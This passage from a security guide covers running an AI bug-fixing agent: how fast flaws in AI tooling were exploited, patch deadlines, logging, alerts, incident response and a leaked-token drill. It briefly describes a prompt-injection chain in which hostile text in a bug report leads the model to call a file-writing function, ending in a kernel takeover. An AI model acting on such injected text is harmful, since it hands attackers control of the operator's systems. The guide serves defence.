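| LMDeploy, an inference server | 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes | Looked for cloud credentials and internal services |
| Langflow, an agent builder | 17 March | Within 20 hours | Stole data shortly before the 25-hour mark |

The PraisonAI figure comes from Clark's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026). The flaw let anyone start the operator's configured agents without logging in, but the scanner only listed the agents. The marimo case, which Sysdig also reported, was a full attack, and the attacker worked from the advisory because no public attack code existed. The Langflow times come from SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026).

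These four cases don't give a typical interval, because Sysdig has a commercial reason to publicise fast ones. The interval also depends on the starting point. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) counts from when LMDeploy appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories, but the project had posted a notice on its own page three days earlier. The interval was about 84 hours when counted from that notice. An operator who followed the project directly would have had three extra days to act.

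Even with those reservations, a monthly update cycle is too slow for anything that strangers can reach, and common practice is slower still. Paubox, an email security company, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, with a median time of 43 days. Tenable, a vulnerability management vendor, cites Verizon's annual breach report as putting the previous year's share at 38%.

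On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets US federal agencies' patching deadlines by risk. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government, summarises the four criteria as public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact. According to CyberScoop, agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and carry out a "forensic triage", a check for signs that somebody has already exploited it. The directive doesn't bind private companies, though Inside Privacy quotes CISA's acting director encouraging others to follow it.

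A three-day deadline would have been too late in all four of Sysdig's cases. The wait can be even longer, because known exploitation is one of the criteria. According to GCVE (2026), CISA added the marimo flaw to its catalogue on 23 April, 15 days after disclosure. Checking for earlier intrusion is therefore at least as valuable as the deadline. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder or recover a stolen key, as users of Docker's credential broker found.

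A company can afford to act fast because few flaws need it. At one large agency that CISA analysed, Paubox reports, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The company in the example separates cutting off access from installing the fix:

| Who can reach the component | Within an hour of the notice | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, directly | Block access | Within 24 hours, and before access returns |
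| Strangers, through reports or packages | Pause the agent | Before the agent restarts |
| Administrators only | Nothing | In the next weekly image |

A script can compare new advisories with the inventory every few minutes and pause the agent when a severe one matches. A false match that pauses it for three hours delays 25 bug reports, which does little harm. A pause would be more disruptive for a company whose agent answers customers, so that company might want a person to decide whether to pause it.

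Fresh microVMs make patching easier. Once the company has rebuilt the image, every new run uses the fixed version, and the last old run ends about 15 minutes later. The host's kernel still needs an update and usually a restart.

### Who has to fix it

Some flaws span several suppliers' products. Suppose hostile text in a report leads the model to call a harness function that writes files anywhere on the host, and a kernel flaw then gives the attacker full control of the machine. The suppliers of the model, the harness and the kernel each have something to fix.

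| Fault | Who supplies the fix | What the company can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the report's instructions | The model's vendor, perhaps only in part | Add the attack to its tests |
| The function accepts any file path | The framework's maintainers, or the company if it wrote the function | Remove the function from the model's tools |
| The kernel lets a program take control | The Linux distributor | Pause the agent until the host has the update |

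The second fault is the one to fix first, because the function should have refused the request whatever the model asked for.

ETSI's standard divides patching duties between developers and system operators, but it doesn't settle who repairs a fault that exists only because two products work together. Several vendors have declined reports of such faults, so the company can't assume a supplier will act. For each component in its inventory, the company should name an employee who follows the supplier's notices and has the authority to switch the component off.

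### What to log

The standard requires logging but doesn't list the fields. For each tool call, the company's log records what the model had read, what it asked for, what the monitor decided, whose authority the action used and what happened:

```
time       10:42:17.204 UTC
run        report 4127, microVM 0831
versions   model, system prompt, policy and image
sources    report text, comment 3, README of one package
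call       push_branch   repo = billing, branch = agent/4127
decision   refused, repository doesn't match
identity   bug-fixing agent, no token issued
result     error returned to the model
previous   hash of the record before this one
```

The `sources` line lists all the outside content that was in the prompt, because nobody can tell which piece caused the call. The list still narrows the search. If three runs include attempts to reach the billing repository and all three prompts contained the same package's README, an investigator can start with that README.

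*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a US government memorandum, gives a useful minimum for logging in the rest of the system. It requires federal agencies to log the identity behind each operation, the network addresses at both ends of a connection, which data somebody read, changed or destroyed, and any change in privileges. Agencies must keep the logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Clocks have to agree so that an investigator can tell whether the token request came before or after the hostile report. The memorandum replaces a 2021 version that made agencies keep vast amounts of data without a clear use.

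Agents can easily produce excessively large logs. If a run has 40 tool calls and each adds 5 KB to the prompt, saving the full prompt after every call takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB, while saving only the new text takes 200 KB. At 200 runs a day, that adds up to about 300 GB a year for full prompts and 15 GB for new text only. The smaller log is also easier to read.

The harness, monitor, broker and firewall send their records to a separate account that the agent can't access. They can add records there but can't change or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The hash in each record makes later changes detectable, as long as the company keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. The harness has to remove secrets from each record before sending it, so that they can't be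 stolen from the log.

The agent's own summary of its work belongs in the log too, but as a claim to check against the other records.

### Alerts that still work

Security teams commonly set alerts for a program that starts a shell, downloads software or searches through files, because intruders do these things. The bug-fixing agent does all of them on a normal run. At 8,000 commands a day, a rule that flagged 1% would raise 80 alerts, and the team would soon stop reading them.

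Attacks that look like legitimate activity are harder to spot, as in the agencies' procurement example. Clark found that requests exploiting PraisonAI's missing login looked identical to legitimate ones in the application's log. Clark expects host alerts for unexpected programs and outgoing connections to catch what an attacker does after breaking in, but not the break-in.

It would be a mistake to exempt the agent from monitoring because it sets off so many alarms, since whoever took it over would inherit the exemption. The company can move the alerts to places where the agent's normal behaviour is narrow:

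- **Cloud metadata service.** Sysdig recommends alerts on any contact with it from an inference server, which has no normal reason to connect to internal addresses. The same alert suits the microVMs, because their only permitted destination is the package mirror.
- **Harness machine.** A shell that starts inside a microVM is routine. On the harness's machine it is a serious warning.
- **Tokens.** The broker should raise an alert if the harness requests a token without a finished patch.
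- **Repository.** Any use of the agent's identity from an address other than the harness's needs immediate attention.

Refused connections need more judgement, because some harmless packages try to send usage statistics during installation. Alerting on each new destination is more useful than alerting on every attempt.

### Respond in order

ETSI's standard requires an incident plan. For an agent, the order of the first steps matters.

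1. **Stop the agent.** The harness takes no new reports and pauses the running microVMs. It has to suspend their automatic deletion as well, because the rule that protects one run from the last would otherwise destroy the evidence.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels every secret that the affected part could use, then tries each one to confirm that it no longer works. Stopping the agent first prevents the harness from requesting new tokens.
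3. **Preserve evidence.** Somebody copies the logs and the paused microVMs' disks to storage that the affected machines can't reach, and records a hash of each copy.
4. **Restore a known good state.** This covers the image, policy, system prompt, package mirror and any notes that the agent saved. The copy has to date from before the intrusion, which may be earlier than the first alert.
5. **Notify.** Authorities, customers and suppliers may all need to know. Legal deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident, so somebody should start on this while others are still doing the earlier steps.

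Restoring the agent doesn't repair what it has already produced. If an intruder controlled the harness for a week, maintainers have to review about 210 pull requests again, starting with the merged ones. At ten minutes each, that takes 35 hours.

### Retire the agent and its parts

When an operator shuts a system down, ETSI requires it to involve the people who control the data and to delete data and configuration details securely. The company should remove accounts and tokens first, because an outsider could use them. It then removes firewall exceptions, scheduled jobs and the tracker connector, deletes the images and saved notes, and asks the model's vendor to delete any stored prompts. If it hosted its own model, it also deletes the weights and any private training data. It keeps the logs under a named owner until their one-year retention period ends, since someone may discover an old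 intrusion after the agent is gone.

The same applies whenever the company replaces a single part. An old token keeps working after the new system no longer needs it, and nobody monitors it.

### A leaked token, hour by hour

Suppose the company moved to tokens that expire after an hour but never cancelled the old token, which works on all 40 repositories. An engineer then pasted a debugging log containing the old token into a public bug report. A week later, on a Monday at 09:00, an outside developer reports the leak to the company.

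| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The engineer on call notes the time, stops the agent and freezes releases from all 40 repositories |
| 09:10 | The engineer cancels the token and confirms that the code-hosting service refuses it, then does the same for the model API key, which is in the same log |
| 09:20 | Colleagues copy the logs and the public page, then take the page down |
| 10:00 | Four engineers check ten repositories each, at 15 minutes per repository |
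| 12:30 | They find that a stranger copied three private repositories and changed the build settings of the billing product on Friday |
| 13:00 | A manager and a lawyer prepare the first warning to the authorities |
| 14:00 | Engineers restore the billing product's settings from before the leak, discard everything built since then, and replace every secret stored in the three copied repositories |
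| 17:00 | The company sends the warning and tells affected customers what it knows |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Deadline for the first warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 09:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification |

The search at 10:00 is quick because the agent stopped using the old token when the broker took over, so any later use of it must be by someone else.

The changed build settings probably make the incident severe, so the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines apply if the company is the billing product's manufacturer. The company could argue that it became aware only at 12:30, when it found the change. Counting from 09:00 leaves the company three and a half hours less to report but avoids that argument. If the copied repositories contained personal data, the company also has 72 hours to notify the regulator under EU data protection law, unless the breach is unlikely to put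 anyone at risk.

The agent can restart once the boundary checks pass, but it goes back to writing only private drafts until the company has searched for any other credentials it forgot to revoke.
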